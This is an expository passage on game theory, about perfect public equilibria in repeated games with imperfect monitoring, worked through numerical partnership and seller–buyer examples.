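If no payoff in $W$ exceeds $K$ in absolute value, the last term is at most $\delta^T K$, which vanishes as $T$ grows. The remaining terms give the player's average payoff from the strategies.

4. The same calculation works from any later history, so the promises are the true continuation payoffs. The enforceability inequality now says that no one-shot deviation pays after any public history, and by the one-shot deviation principle the profile is a PPE.

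The construction needs $v$ only to be in $B(W)$, so it proves slightly more: every payoff in $B(W)$ is a PPE payoff too.

Step 3 uses boundedness. Suppose the partners always shirk, earning 0, but "support" a payoff of 1 today by promising $1/0.9 = 1.111$ tomorrow whatever the signal. They support 1.111 by promising 1.235 the day after, and so on, like a debt rolled over with interest. Each promise satisfies promise keeping, and because no promise depends on the signal, shirking is a best reply. The set $\{1, 1.111, 1.235, \dots\}$ therefore generates itself, although the partners never earn anything. The promise for period 12 is already 3.19, more than any payoff in the stage game. Requiring the set to be bounded excludes such schemes. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, considers only sets of feasible payoffs, which are bounded, while Levin states the result without the condition.

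PPE payoffs are averages of stage-game payoffs, so $E$ is bounded. Since $E$ is self-generating, $E \subseteq B(E)$, and $B(E)$ contains only PPE payoffs, so $E = B(E)$. Any other bounded set with $W = B(W)$ is also self-generating and so lies inside $E$. The set of PPE payoffs is thus the largest bounded fixed point of $B$. The word "largest" is needed because the set containing only $(0,0)$ is a fixed point in the partnership at every discount factor.

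### Two payoffs that support each other

At $\delta = 0.7$, the profile in which the partners work after a good signal and shirk after a bad one has the values 1.725 and 0.549. We can show that these are equilibrium payoffs without mentioning the profile by letting $W$ contain only the vectors $(1.725, 1.725)$ and $(0.549, 0.549)$. For each vector, we promise both partners 1.725 after a good signal and 0.549 after a bad one, a gap of 1.176.

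Decompose the higher payoff by having both partners work:

$$0.3 \times 2 + 0.7\,(0.9 \times 1.725 + 0.1 \times 0.549) = 1.725.$$

For the lower payoff, let both shirk:

$$0.3 \times 0 + 0.7\,(0.2 \times 1.725 + 0.8 \times 0.549) = 0.549.$$

At this discount factor, mutual effort requires a gap of at least $0.3/0.28 = 1.071$, and mutual shirking requires a gap of at most $0.3/0.21 = 1.429$. A gap of 1.176 satisfies both conditions, so the set is self-generating. Levin does the same for his noisy prisoners' dilemma.

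These are the same two equations and two inequalities as in the state-by-state check, and this correspondence holds in general. The values of any automaton's states form a bounded set, which is self-generating if the profile is a PPE. Conversely, a self-generating set can be made into an automaton by using its payoff vectors as states and the promises as the transition rule.

The set can also reveal equilibria that nobody has proposed. Suppose we apply $B$ once to the two payoffs, without letting the partners randomise. Mutual effort requires a gap above 1.071 between the promises, so it yields only 1.725. Mutual shirking allows all four ways of assigning the two promises to the two signals, and yields 0.384, 0.549, 1.043 and 1.208. All five are PPE payoffs. In the equilibrium worth 1.043, for instance, the partners shirk in the first period and then begin the working phase only if the first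 signal is bad. Although this rewards a bad signal, neither partner can gain by deviating.

### Narrowing the interval from 2 to 1.75

We can find the best symmetric payoff by starting with a set that is certainly too large and using $B$ to shrink it. We consider strongly symmetric equilibria at $\delta = 0.9$, with public randomisation. No symmetric payoff exceeds 2, and a partner who always shirks gets at least 0, so all equilibrium payoffs lie in $[0, 2]$.

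Suppose that the promises can be anything in $[0, V]$. The highest payoff for today comes from having both partners work, promising $V$ after a good signal and as little less as possible after a bad one, which means $V - 0.278$. A bad signal arrives with probability 0.1, so this is worth

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9\,(V - 0.1 \times 0.278) = 0.175 + 0.9V.$$

The lowest payoff is still 0, since the partners can shirk today and promise a continuation payoff of 0. Public randomisation makes every payoff between the lowest and highest attainable. One application of $B$ therefore turns $[0, V]$ into $[0,\ 0.175 + 0.9V]$. Repeated applications lower the upper end from 2 to 1.975, then to 1.9525, and towards 1.75. For general $\delta$, the upper end after $n$ rounds is $1.75 + 0.25\,\delta^n$, as long as the interval is wide enough to contain the gap in continuation payoffs that effort requires.

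| Rounds | δ = 0.57 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.893 | 1.925 | 1.975 | 1.998 |
| 2 | 1.831 | 1.873 | 1.953 | 1.995 |
| 3 | 1.044 | 1.836 | 1.932 | 1.993 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1.757 | 1.837 | 1.976 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 1.750 | 1.751 | 1.901 |

After $n$ rounds, the upper end is what the partners could get if they played for $n$ periods and then collected any payoff they chose in $[0,2]$, whether or not an equilibrium could deliver it. The starting value of 2 is 0.25 too high, and $n$ periods of discounting reduce that error to $0.25\,\delta^n$. The error shrinks more slowly when the players are more patient, so getting within 0.001 of the correct value takes 16 rounds at $\delta = 0.7$, 53 at 0.9 and 550 at 0.99.

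The column for $\delta = 0.57$ lies just below grim trigger's threshold of 0.588. At this discount factor, effort requires a gap of 1.886. The intervals $[0, 2]$ and $[0, 1.893]$ are wide enough, so cooperation survives two rounds. The next interval, $[0, 1.831]$, is too narrow. From then on the partners can only shirk, and the upper end falls by 43 per cent a round toward zero.

At $\delta = 0.9$, the limit $[0, 1.75]$ generates itself. Its upper end requires continuation payoffs of 1.75 after a good signal and 1.472 after a bad one. A public draw that gives 1.75 with probability 0.841 and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 1.472. Using this draw after a bad signal gives the tolerant trigger, with the same forgiveness probability. The iteration produces this equilibrium without our having to guess it first, and also proves that no strongly symmetric equilibrium does better.

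One could also find the fixed point directly by solving $V = 0.175 + 0.9V$, but would then need to check separately that the interval is wide enough to support effort. Levin sets out the corresponding problem for general symmetric games. At $\delta = 0.5$ the analogous equation also gives 1.75, but effort would require a gap of 2.5, which does not fit in the interval, so only mutual shirking is an equilibrium.

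If the partners need not behave alike, the sets are two-dimensional and computing them takes much more arithmetic. Karabegovic (2024), in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*, computes them by finding the payoffs that each action profile can generate and then including all averages of those payoffs. One example has the same payoff table as the partnership but less informative signals, which are good with probability 2/3 if both partners work, 1/2 if one works and 1/4 if neither does. At $\delta = 0.9$ the algorithm stops after 44 rounds, when the area of the set changes by less than 0.005 from one round to the next. At 0.8 and below, Karabegovic finds only mutual shirking. With these signals, the formula for the best symmetric payoff gives $2 - (1/3)/(1/6) = 0$ at every discount factor, so any cooperation between more patient partners would have to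 be asymmetric.

Stopping the iteration early gives only an upper bound on the equilibrium payoffs, and a small last step is weak evidence that the bound is tight. In the symmetric example, the remaining distance to the limit is always nine times the last step at $\delta = 0.9$ and 99 times at $\delta = 0.99$.

### Why the iteration ends at the right set

If $W$ contains $E$, then $B(W)$ contains $B(E)$, which is $E$, so applying $B$ repeatedly never discards an equilibrium payoff. Showing that the limit contains only equilibrium payoffs requires a compactness argument (a set of payoff vectors is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary).

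Suppose that $v$ survives every round. In each round some action profile and some promises decompose it. There are only finitely many pure action profiles, so one of them must occur in infinitely many rounds, and because the promises all lie in a bounded region, some sequence of them converges. The limiting promises lie in every one of the shrinking sets. They also still enforce the action profile, because the incentive constraints are weak inequalities and a weak inequality that holds all along a sequence holds in the limit. So $v$ is decomposable on the limit set. The limit set is therefore bounded and self-generating, and all its members are PPE payoffs. (If players can randomise, the mixed profiles converge along a sequence too, and the argument is the same.)

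It follows that $E$ is compact, so if any equilibrium exists, each player has a best one. Ray proves compactness for observed actions without iterating, by showing that the set of equilibrium payoffs remains self-generating when its boundary points are added. The same argument works for noisy signals.

### More patience

At $\delta = 0.9$, the profile that follows the last signal is not an equilibrium, but with public randomisation the players can still achieve its payoffs in equilibrium.

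Suppose promises $w(y)$ support a payoff $v$ at discount factor $\delta$, and the players become more patient, with discount factor $\delta'$. Replace each promise by an average of the old promise and $v$ itself:

$$w'(y) = \lambda v + (1-\lambda)\,w(y), \qquad 1-\lambda = \frac{\delta(1-\delta')}{\delta'(1-\delta)}.$$

More patient players give the future more weight, and the new promises vary less with the signal. With this $\lambda$ the two changes cancel, so the same actions remain best replies, and the total is still $v$. Wolitzky uses this argument to show that if the set of PPE payoffs is convex (it contains every average of its members), an increase in patience never removes a payoff from it.

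Raising the discount factor from 0.7 to 0.9 makes $1-\lambda$ equal to 0.259. After each signal, the partners use a public draw to decide whether to stay in their current state, with probability 0.741, or follow the old rule. A bad signal now moves them from working to shirking only about a quarter of the time, and a good signal moves them back with the same probability. The old profile's rewards and punishments were too strong for more patient partners, and the draw weakens them. The gap between expected continuation payoffs after good and bad signals falls from 1.176 to 0.305, which lies between the limits of 0.278 and 0.370. The partners still get 1.725 in the working state and 0.549 in the shirking state.

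Public randomisation always makes the payoff set convex. Without it, the effect of patience is less regular, though examples of this need care. Ray considers a game with observed actions in which each player chooses A, B or C. Each player gets 4 if both play A, 2 if both play B and 0 if both play C. Both playing A is the only one-shot equilibrium. The minmax payoff is 1, which is also the most a player can get by deviating when both should play C. In the proposed profile, both players play B for ever and respond to any deviation with two periods of C. At $\delta = 0.707$ the punishment gives each player exactly 1. If the players are slightly more patient, it gives them more than 1, while three periods of C would be too harsh for them to accept. Ray infers that no equilibrium then gives the players exactly 1.

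That is true of punishments of this form, but the set method shows that it is not true of all equilibria. Let $W$ be the set of payoff pairs in which both players get the same amount, anywhere from 1 to 4, and suppose the players punish every deviation by restarting at 1.

- To support a payoff $v$ of at most $4\delta$, have both play C today and promise $v/\delta$. A player who deviates gets at most $(1-\delta) + \delta = 1$, which is no improvement.
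- To support a payoff of at least $4 - 3\delta$, have both play A, which is already a best reply, and promise whatever makes up the total.

Together these cover the whole interval once $\delta$ is at least $4/7$, or about 0.571. The payoff of 1 is therefore available when $\delta$ is 0.707, just above 0.707, or well below it. The players reach this payoff by switching between C and A in an irregular but predetermined pattern, with no random draw.

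Yamamoto (2010), in *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games*, constructs a counterexample, a game whose set of subgame perfect payoffs is not convex without public randomisation, however patient the players are. In the same game, the set of payoffs from pure-strategy equilibria can lose members as $\delta$ rises. Such irregularities matter less as $\delta$ approaches 1, where predetermined sequences of actions can replace random draws. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, prove that sufficiently patient players who observe one another's actions can reach any feasible, individually rational payoffs without a public draw.

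### More precise signals

Kandori's *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1992) shows that better signals expand the set of equilibrium payoffs, as greater patience does. One signal is better than another, in Blackwell's sense, if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that one can produce the second by observing the first and adding noise that doesn't depend on the actions.

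Suppose someone misreports the partnership's signal one time in ten. The chance of a good report is then 0.82 if both work, 0.5 if one does and 0.26 if neither does. The best symmetric payoff falls from 1.75 to $2 - 0.18/0.32 = 1.44$, and cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.685 instead of 0.588.

The proof starts with any promises that work with the garbled signal. With the original signal, the players are instead promised, after each $y$, the average of what the garbled signal would have led to. Whatever actions they choose, they expect the same continuation payoffs as before, so their incentives and total payoffs are the same. The averages are available as promises if the payoff set is convex, which public randomisation again helps to ensure. The comparison holds the expected payoffs of the stage game fixed.

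This criterion doesn't rank many changes that look like improvements. For example, it doesn't rank raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.95 while leaving $q$ at 0.5 and $r$ at 0.2, because no added noise can turn 0.95 into 0.9 without also changing $q$ or $r$. The change makes it easier to induce both partners to work but harder to let one shirk while the other works. At $\delta = 0.9$, the shirking partner's gap may now be at most 0.247 instead of 0.278. Kandori's theorem does not determine whether the set of all PPE payoffs grows.

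Kim and Obara (2023), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, find that a weaker criterion is enough when players are very patient. Their simplest illustration is a signal that is more informative than another but often fails to appear. In the partnership, suppose the alternative to the misreported signal is an accurate one that arrives in only half of the periods on average, with no signal in the others. Neither is a garbling of the other. At $\delta = 0.7$, the misreported signal supports a symmetric payoff of 1.44, while the accurate one supports nothing above 0 because its punishments come too seldom to deter shirking. At $\delta = 0.741$ and above, the partners are patient enough for these rarer punishments to work, and the accurate signal supports 1.75.

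Kandori's result applies to games in which every period is alike. Kim and Obara cite a 2019 counterexample for stochastic games, in which a state such as demand changes from period to period. In these games, the next state can be evidence of what the players did, but it also determines which punishments are available. Even if a deviation tends to lead to a particular state, the players may have no severe punishment to impose there. Better information can therefore fail to expand the set of equilibrium payoffs at a fixed discount factor. It does expand the set in the limit as players become extremely patient, provided the payoffs satisfy a condition on their dimension.

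## Games with no pure one-shot equilibrium and the question of existence

The partnership game always has at least one PPE, in which both partners shirk for ever. Some other games have no such obvious equilibrium, because in every combination of pure actions some player would rather switch. These games raise three separate questions: whether any PPE exists, whether one exists in which nobody randomises, and whether one exists that does more than repeat an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

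### Repeating a one-shot equilibrium

If players may randomise, every finite stage game has a one-shot equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. If they play it after every public history, continuation payoffs do not depend on the signal, so the condition ruling out profitable one-shot deviations is just the condition for a one-shot equilibrium. Every repeated game with a finite stage game therefore has a PPE, at any discount factor and with any signals. If there are several one-shot equilibria, the players can also play them in a predetermined order. Making the next equilibrium depend on the signal is riskier, because players then have a reason to influence the signal.

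An equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist in pure strategies, to which Abreu and colleagues restricted their theory. Ray assumes that the stage game has a pure one-shot equilibrium. Without such an assumption, the largest self-generating set may be empty.

With infinitely many actions, even a mixed one-shot equilibrium can fail to exist. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the higher number wins a prize of 1, which they split if they tie. Whatever probabilities one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win at least 99 per cent of the time. Each player's expected payoff in equilibrium would therefore have to be at least 0.99, which is impossible because the two payoffs sum to 1. Repeating the game doesn't help, since each player can name such a number in every period.

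The usual remedy is to assume compact action sets and payoffs that are continuous in the actions. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) proves that such games have a mixed-strategy equilibrium, and playing it in every period is a PPE. These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. If the players in the example choose numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, payoffs still jump at a tie, but both choosing 1 is an equilibrium.

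Continuous signals cause less trouble for existence, because players who repeat a one-shot equilibrium ignore the signals. Expected payoffs only have to be well defined and continuous in the actions. Describing the other equilibria is harder. Fudenberg and colleagues say that their characterisation of what patient players can achieve extends easily to infinitely many actions, but that infinitely many signals would raise measure-theoretic complications, which they leave aside.

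The argument also depends on every period being the same. *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information* (Robson, Harris and Reny 1995) starts from a well-behaved dynamic game that has no subgame perfect equilibrium, and shows that a public random draw restores existence in that game and in a large class of others. Repeated games don't need the draw for an equilibrium to exist.

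### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and pays 1 if they differ. For any pair of choices, one player would gain by switching, so the only one-shot equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

Repeated matching pennies has no pure PPE at any discount factor. In a pure PPE, the public history determines each player's next action, and the opponent knows that history. The first player could therefore match the second player's coin in every period and average 1, so the equilibrium must give her at least 1. The second player could mismatch in every period, so it must also give him at least 1. This is impossible because their payoffs always add up to 0. There is still no pure equilibrium if players can also use their own past actions, because an opponent who knows a pure strategy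 and the signals can work out those actions.

Wolitzky notes that for pure-strategy equilibria the relevant lower bound is the pure minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can impose on a player by using pure actions. In matching pennies this is 1 for both players. If no feasible payoff vector gives every player at least their pure minmax payoff, no pure PPE exists, however patient the players are.

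The only PPE of repeated matching pennies is for both players to toss a fair coin in every period. Each player can secure an average payoff of 0 this way, so in any PPE both get exactly 0 after every public history. Continuation payoffs therefore can't reward or punish either player, and play in each period must be an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

### A pure equilibrium that the one-shot game lacks

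The next game also has no pure one-shot equilibrium, but repeating it creates a pure one. The players observe each other's actions, and the row player's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

At UL the column player prefers R, at UR the row player prefers D, at DR the column player prefers L, and at DL the row player prefers U, so no pure action profile is a one-shot equilibrium. In the only one-shot equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one half, and their expected payoffs are 1.5 and 2.

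Suppose that they play UL. After any deviation they play DR once and then return to UL, and if anyone deviates from DR they play DR again. The automaton has two states. The UL state is worth 3 to each player. The DR state is worth $(1-\delta)\times 1 + 3\delta = 1+2\delta$ to the row player and $3\delta$ to the column player. That leaves four one-shot deviations to check:

| State | Player | Payoff from following | Payoff from deviating | Following is best when |
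|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Row | $3$ | $2(1-\delta)+\delta(1+2\delta)$ | always |
| UL | Column | $3$ | $4(1-\delta)+3\delta^2$ | $\delta \ge 1/3$ |
| DR | Row | $1+2\delta$ | $\delta(1+2\delta)$ | always |
| DR | Column | $3\delta$ | $(1-\delta)+3\delta^2$ | $\delta \ge 1/3$ |

Both conditions for the column player simplify to $(3\delta-1)(1-\delta) \ge 0$. In either state, deviating gives the column player 1 more today but leads to DR instead of UL tomorrow, which gives 3 less. The deviation is not profitable if $3\delta \ge 1$.

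Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, calls such profiles simple. They consist of one initial path and a punishment path for each player, which restarts if that player deviates from it. The players could also punish a deviation by repeating the mixed one-shot equilibrium forever, but that gives the column player a payoff of 2 instead of $3\delta$ and works only if $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Ray compares similar punishments for two competing firms. Reverting to the one-shot equilibrium supports collusion if $\delta$ is at least 5/8, while a single period of very high output followed by a return to collusion supports it if $\delta$ is at least 3/5.

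When $\delta$ is below 1/3, this game has no pure PPE. In each of the four outcomes, one player can gain exactly 1 by switching. To deter that player, the continuation payoff from complying must exceed the one from deviating by at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is more than 2. The row player can always get at least 1 and never gets more than 3, so a gap that large is impossible. This rules out UR and DL, where the row player is tempted to switch. With only UL and DR left, the column player also gets between 1 and 3, so the same argument rules out those two outcomes.

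Randomising doesn't help at these discount factors. The column player's best payoff in any equilibrium is at most 3, because L never gives more than 3 and a row player who is certain of R plays D. If only one player randomises, the two actions must be equally good for that player although their current payoffs differ by 1, which again requires a gap of more than 2 between continuation payoffs. So both must randomise in every period. Indifference then fixes the column player's payoff at $2 + \delta(2x-y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts by which the expected continuation payoffs after L and R exceed 2. If the column player's equilibrium payoffs covered a range of length $k$, this formula would limit that range to at most $3\delta k$, which is less than $k$ unless $k = 0$. The same calculation for the row player gives a bound of $2\delta k$, so that player's range is also zero. Continuation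 payoffs therefore never vary, and the only PPE is the repeated mixed equilibrium.

In this game, a pure PPE and a PPE that improves on one-shot play thus become possible at the same discount factor. This does not hold in general. Berg and Schoenmakers (2017), in *Construction of subgame-perfect mixed-strategy equilibria in repeated games*, found that mixed strategies can support certain payoffs at much lower discount factors than pure ones.

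The pure equilibrium also survives some noise. Suppose the players see only a public report of the outcome, which is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise names one of the other three outcomes at random. They play UL next if the report matches what they were supposed to play, and DR if it doesn't. The column player still gains 1 by deviating, but the chance of DR next period rises by only $1-\tfrac43\varepsilon$, so the condition becomes

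$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{3-4\varepsilon}.$$

When one report in ten is false, the threshold is 0.385. Honest players are now sometimes punished, so at $\delta = 0.5$ the UL state is worth 2.9 to the row player and 2.85 to the column player.

### When the analyst restricts the actions

Fudenberg and colleagues allow for restrictions on which action profiles an equilibrium may prescribe, and point out that an equilibrium might then not exist. A restriction could, for example, allow only pure profiles or only those in which everyone acts alike. It applies after every public history, although players may still deviate to any action.

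An equilibrium exists if one of the allowed profiles is a one-shot equilibrium. Finite symmetric games have a symmetric one-shot equilibrium, possibly in mixed actions, so their repeated versions always have a strongly symmetric equilibrium. An equilibrium can also exist when no allowed profile is a one-shot equilibrium. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that a repeated game can have a pure equilibrium at high discount factors even when the one-shot game has none, as in the game with outcomes UL and DR.

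Their method for patient players repeatedly narrows the set of candidate payoffs. If only one payoff vector remains, continuation payoffs can't vary with the signal, so the players must play a one-shot equilibrium in every period. If the restriction on strategies allows no one-shot equilibrium with that payoff, the repeated game has no equilibrium satisfying the restriction at any discount factor.

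They also study the requirement that play be efficient after every history, so that the players never all prefer some other outcome. In the game above, the row player must then always play U. The column player can get 4 in every period by playing R, which leaves the row player with 0, less than the 1 available from D, so no PPE satisfies the requirement, however patient the players are. If play must be efficient only as long as nobody deviates, the players can use DR as a threat and each get exactly 3 whenever $\delta \ge 1/3$.

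### Equilibria that do not depend on the exact discount factor

A Blackwell PPE is a strategy profile that remains a PPE at every sufficiently high discount factor. Every finite game has one, because repeating a one-shot equilibrium qualifies. The profile that plays UL and punishes with DR is also a Blackwell PPE.

This requirement rules out most randomisation. Cavounidis and colleagues prove this for games with imperfect public monitoring and no public randomisation. For almost all payoffs and signal probabilities, a Blackwell PPE in these games prescribes either a pure action profile or a one-shot equilibrium after every public history. The proof combines three observations.

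1. A player who randomises between two actions must be indifferent between them at every discount factor in some interval. Let $d_t$ be the difference in expected payoff that the choice makes $t$ periods later. Then $d_0 + \delta d_1 + \delta^2 d_2 + \dots$ equals zero throughout the interval, which is possible only if every $d_t$ is zero. For example, an action that earns 1 more next period and 1.25 less in the period after that breaks even at $\delta = 0.8$ but loses at 0.9. The two actions must therefore earn the same today and the same in each later period taken separately.
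2. If the prescribed profile is not a one-shot equilibrium, some player would gain today by deviating. To prevent this, future play must depend on today's signal.
3. The randomising player's two actions normally lead to different signal probabilities. In the first period in which play depends on today's signal, they therefore normally lead to different expected payoffs as well, which contradicts the first observation. Only an exact coincidence in the probabilities could avoid this.

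Suppose a partner can work in the morning or in the evening, with the same effort. If the other partner also works, a good signal has probability 0.9 after morning work and 0.89 after evening work. Under grim trigger, the partner is always better off after a good signal than after a bad one, and so strictly prefers to work in the morning. An elaborate rule for future play could make morning and evening work equally good at one discount factor, but not at a whole range of discount factors.

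This restriction can lower payoffs. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example with the partnership's payoff table in which the probability of a good signal is 0.9 if both partners work, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Very patient partners who use pure actions can get at most about 1 each in a symmetric equilibrium. If each shirks about one time in twenty, they can get 1.042. One partner's effort changes the probability of a good signal by only 0.1 when the other works but by 0.7 when the other shirks, so occasional shirking makes the signal more informative. However, working always lowers a partner's payoff today by 1, so a partner will randomise only if future play makes up for exactly that loss, and this requires knowing $\delta$.

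Players can still reach many payoffs with pure actions. Every Blackwell PPE gives each player at least the lower of their pure minmax payoff and their worst one-shot equilibrium payoff. Conversely, sufficiently patient players can reach any payoff vector in the interior of the feasible set that satisfies these bounds, under two conditions. First, at every pure action profile, the signals must allow the players to tell one player's deviations from another's. Second, for at least one action profile, there must be a group of signals that becomes less likely whenever any one player deviates.

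The proof starts from an equilibrium that works for a small range of discount factors and extends it to all higher ones by "rebooting". After each period, the players discard the history with probability $\rho$ and start again. Nothing a player does today matters after a restart, so incentives at $\delta$ are the same as at $\delta(1-\rho)$ without restarts.

The partnership profile that follows the last signal was an equilibrium only for $\delta$ between 0.667 and 0.769. With a public draw, this method extends it to higher $\delta$. If the partners restart in the working state with probability 0.25 after each period, the effective discount factor $0.75\,\delta$ lies in this range for every $\delta$ from 0.889 up. With the restart probability fixed at 0.25, the partners get 1.744 each at $\delta = 0.9$ and 1.691 at 0.99.

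Without a public draw, the players must produce the randomness themselves. From time to time they enter a test phase, in which everyone plays the action profile from the second condition. They restart or continue depending on whether the signals fall in the chosen group. Players could manipulate the test, so passing it must give everyone better payoffs than failing it. Cavounidis and colleagues do not know whether the result needs some version of the second condition.

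If there is a public random draw and each player's action produces its own separate signal, some randomised profiles that are not one-shot equilibria become usable again. Players can use the draw to randomise their response to the signals so that all the actions a player mixes over lead to the same distribution of future play. A player who is indifferent between those actions today then stays indifferent at every discount factor.

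## A seller facing new buyers, and profiles that randomise

In the games so far, every player stays for ever, but a shop may stay open for decades while most of its customers buy once. Game theorists model such customers as short-lived players, each of whom sees the public history, plays for one period and cares only about that period's payoff. Including them requires one change to the definition of PPE, which Fudenberg and colleagues include in theirs. After every public history, each long-lived player must still maximise her average payoff, while each short-lived player must choose a best reply to the others' play in that period.

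Short-lived players can destroy cooperation altogether. Suppose one partner in the partnership game stays and the other is new every period. The newcomers always shirk, because shirking earns them 1 more and they won't be there to receive any future reward. The partner who stays can't gain anything from a good signal, so she shirks too. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) make this point about the prisoner's dilemma in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*. Cooperation has a better chance if the short-lived player's best reply depends on what he expects the long-lived player to do.

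### High or low quality

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, discuss a game of this kind. A seller chooses high or low quality, and a new buyer each period chooses the premium or the basic product without seeing the quality. The seller's payoff comes first:

| | Premium | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A buyer who expects high quality with probability $h$ gets $3h$ from the premium product and $1+h$ from the basic one, so he buys premium only if $h$ is at least 1/2. The seller earns 1 more from low quality than from high quality, whichever product the buyer chooses. The only one-shot equilibrium is therefore low quality and the basic product, which gives the seller 1.

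After each period, everyone sees a signal that is good with probability 0.9 if quality was high and 0.5 if it was low. A buyer may learn more by using the product, but, as Mailath and Samuelson point out, this is irrelevant if he doesn't tell later buyers. Whether later buyers know what he bought also makes no difference. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, explain why for a nearly identical game. The seller cares only about her expected continuation payoff after each signal, and a public draw can deliver it directly.

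The seller's lowest PPE payoff is 1. She can always choose low quality in every period, which gives her 3 or 1 each time, so in any PPE her continuation payoff is at least 1 after any history, including one that ends in a bad signal. She gets exactly 1 when the one-shot equilibrium is repeated for ever.

Let $V$ be the seller's highest PPE payoff. Consider the first period, after any public draw, of an equilibrium that gives her $V$.

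- If she chooses low quality for certain, the buyer chooses basic. She gets 1 today and at most $V$ from tomorrow on, so $V \le (1-\delta) + \delta V$, which means $V \le 1$.
- If she chooses high quality with positive probability, high quality must be a best reply. It earns her at most 2 today. As in the partnership, a bad signal must lower her continuation payoff by at least $(1-\delta)/(0.4\,\delta)$. The continuation payoff after a good signal is at most $V$, and a bad signal arrives with probability 0.1 after high quality. Hence

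$$V \le 2(1-\delta) + \delta\left[V - 0.1\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{0.4\,\delta}\right] = 1.75(1-\delta) + \delta V,$$

which means $V \le 1.75$.

All continuation payoffs therefore lie between 1 and 1.75, and the gap between those after good and bad signals is at most 0.75. High quality requires

$$\frac{1-\delta}{0.4\,\delta} \le 0.75, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{10}{13} \approx 0.769.$$

At lower discount factors, the seller is not willing to choose high quality after any history, even with a small probability. Every buyer therefore buys the basic product, and the seller's only PPE payoff is 1.

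From $10/13$ up, she can get 1.75 through a tolerant trigger like the partnership's. The players start with high quality and premium, and after a bad signal a public draw decides whether they switch for ever to low quality and the basic product. The draw must make her expected continuation payoff exactly $(1-\delta)/(0.4\,\delta)$ lower than 1.75:

| δ | Required gap | Payoff after a bad signal | Chance that a bad signal ends high quality |
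|---|---|---|---|
| 10/13 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 0.278 | 1.472 | 0.370 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 1.725 | 0.034 |

At $\delta = 0.9$, high quality gives the seller $0.2 + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 1.75 + 0.1 \times 1.472) = 1.75$, and low quality gives her $0.3 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 1.75 + 0.5 \times 1.472)$, which is also 1.75. The buyers expect high quality, so they prefer premium. After the switch, no player can gain by changing back alone.

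The players can reach any payoff between 1 and 1.75 by using a public draw at the start to choose between this equilibrium and the repeated one-shot equilibrium. The seller's set of PPE payoffs is $\{1\}$ for $\delta < 10/13$ and $[1, 1.75]$ for $\delta \geq 10/13$. The set jumps at the threshold because the most the seller can lose, 0.75, is the same at every discount factor where high quality is possible.

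The seller's maximum payoff equals the best symmetric payoff in the partnership, because the loss term $(1-p)/(p-q)$ is again 0.25. Fudenberg and Levine describe the two settings as essentially equivalent, since players can't punish one player by rewarding another in either setting. The partnership requires less patience, with a discount factor of only 0.588, because the partners' payoffs can fall from 1.75 to 0, whereas the seller's can't fall below 1.

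With general signal probabilities, the seller's condition is $\delta(2p-q) \ge 1$, so high quality is possible at some discount factor only if $2p > 1+q$. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, the probabilities of a good signal are $p = 2/3$ and $q = 1/3$, so $2p$ equals $1+q$ and the seller produces low quality in every period, however patient she is.

Restricting attention to PPE excludes none of the seller's equilibrium payoffs, because Nash equilibrium, PPE and sequential equilibrium all have the same outcomes in this game (Vong 2026, *The fragility of reputation effects*). The buyers have no past actions of their own to condition on, so the seller always has a best reply that depends only on the signals.

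### How to check a mixed action

Buyers will buy premium even if quality is high only half the time. If the seller tossed a fair coin each period to choose quality, she would average 2.5 from premium buyers instead of 2, so it might seem that she could earn more than 1.75 by randomising.

She can't, because nobody sees the coin. If she preferred one of the two qualities, she would choose it every time and claim that the coin had told her to. For a long-lived player who randomises, the equilibrium condition therefore becomes an equality for every action she plays with positive probability. If $\alpha$ is the mixed profile and $v_i$ her payoff, then

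$$v_i = (1-\delta)u_i(a_i,\alpha_{-i}) + \delta\sum_y \pi(y\mid a_i,\alpha_{-i})\,w_i(y)$$

for each action $a_i$ that she uses, and the right-hand side must be no greater than $v_i$ for each action she doesn't use. A short-lived player who randomises must be indifferent in terms of the current payoff alone.

The equilibrium at $\delta = 0.9$ already makes the seller indifferent, so we can replace high quality with a coin toss until the switch. Buyers expect 1.5 from either product and may as well buy premium. The seller's payoff is

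$$0.1 \times 2.5 + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 1.75 + 0.3 \times 1.472) = 1.75.$$

She earns more per period than before, but bad signals are three times as frequent, so the premium phase lasts 9 periods on average instead of 27. These effects must cancel because the coin toss and high quality every time are both worth 1.75 to her. The buyers are worse off, since each gets 1.5 instead of 3 while the phase lasts.

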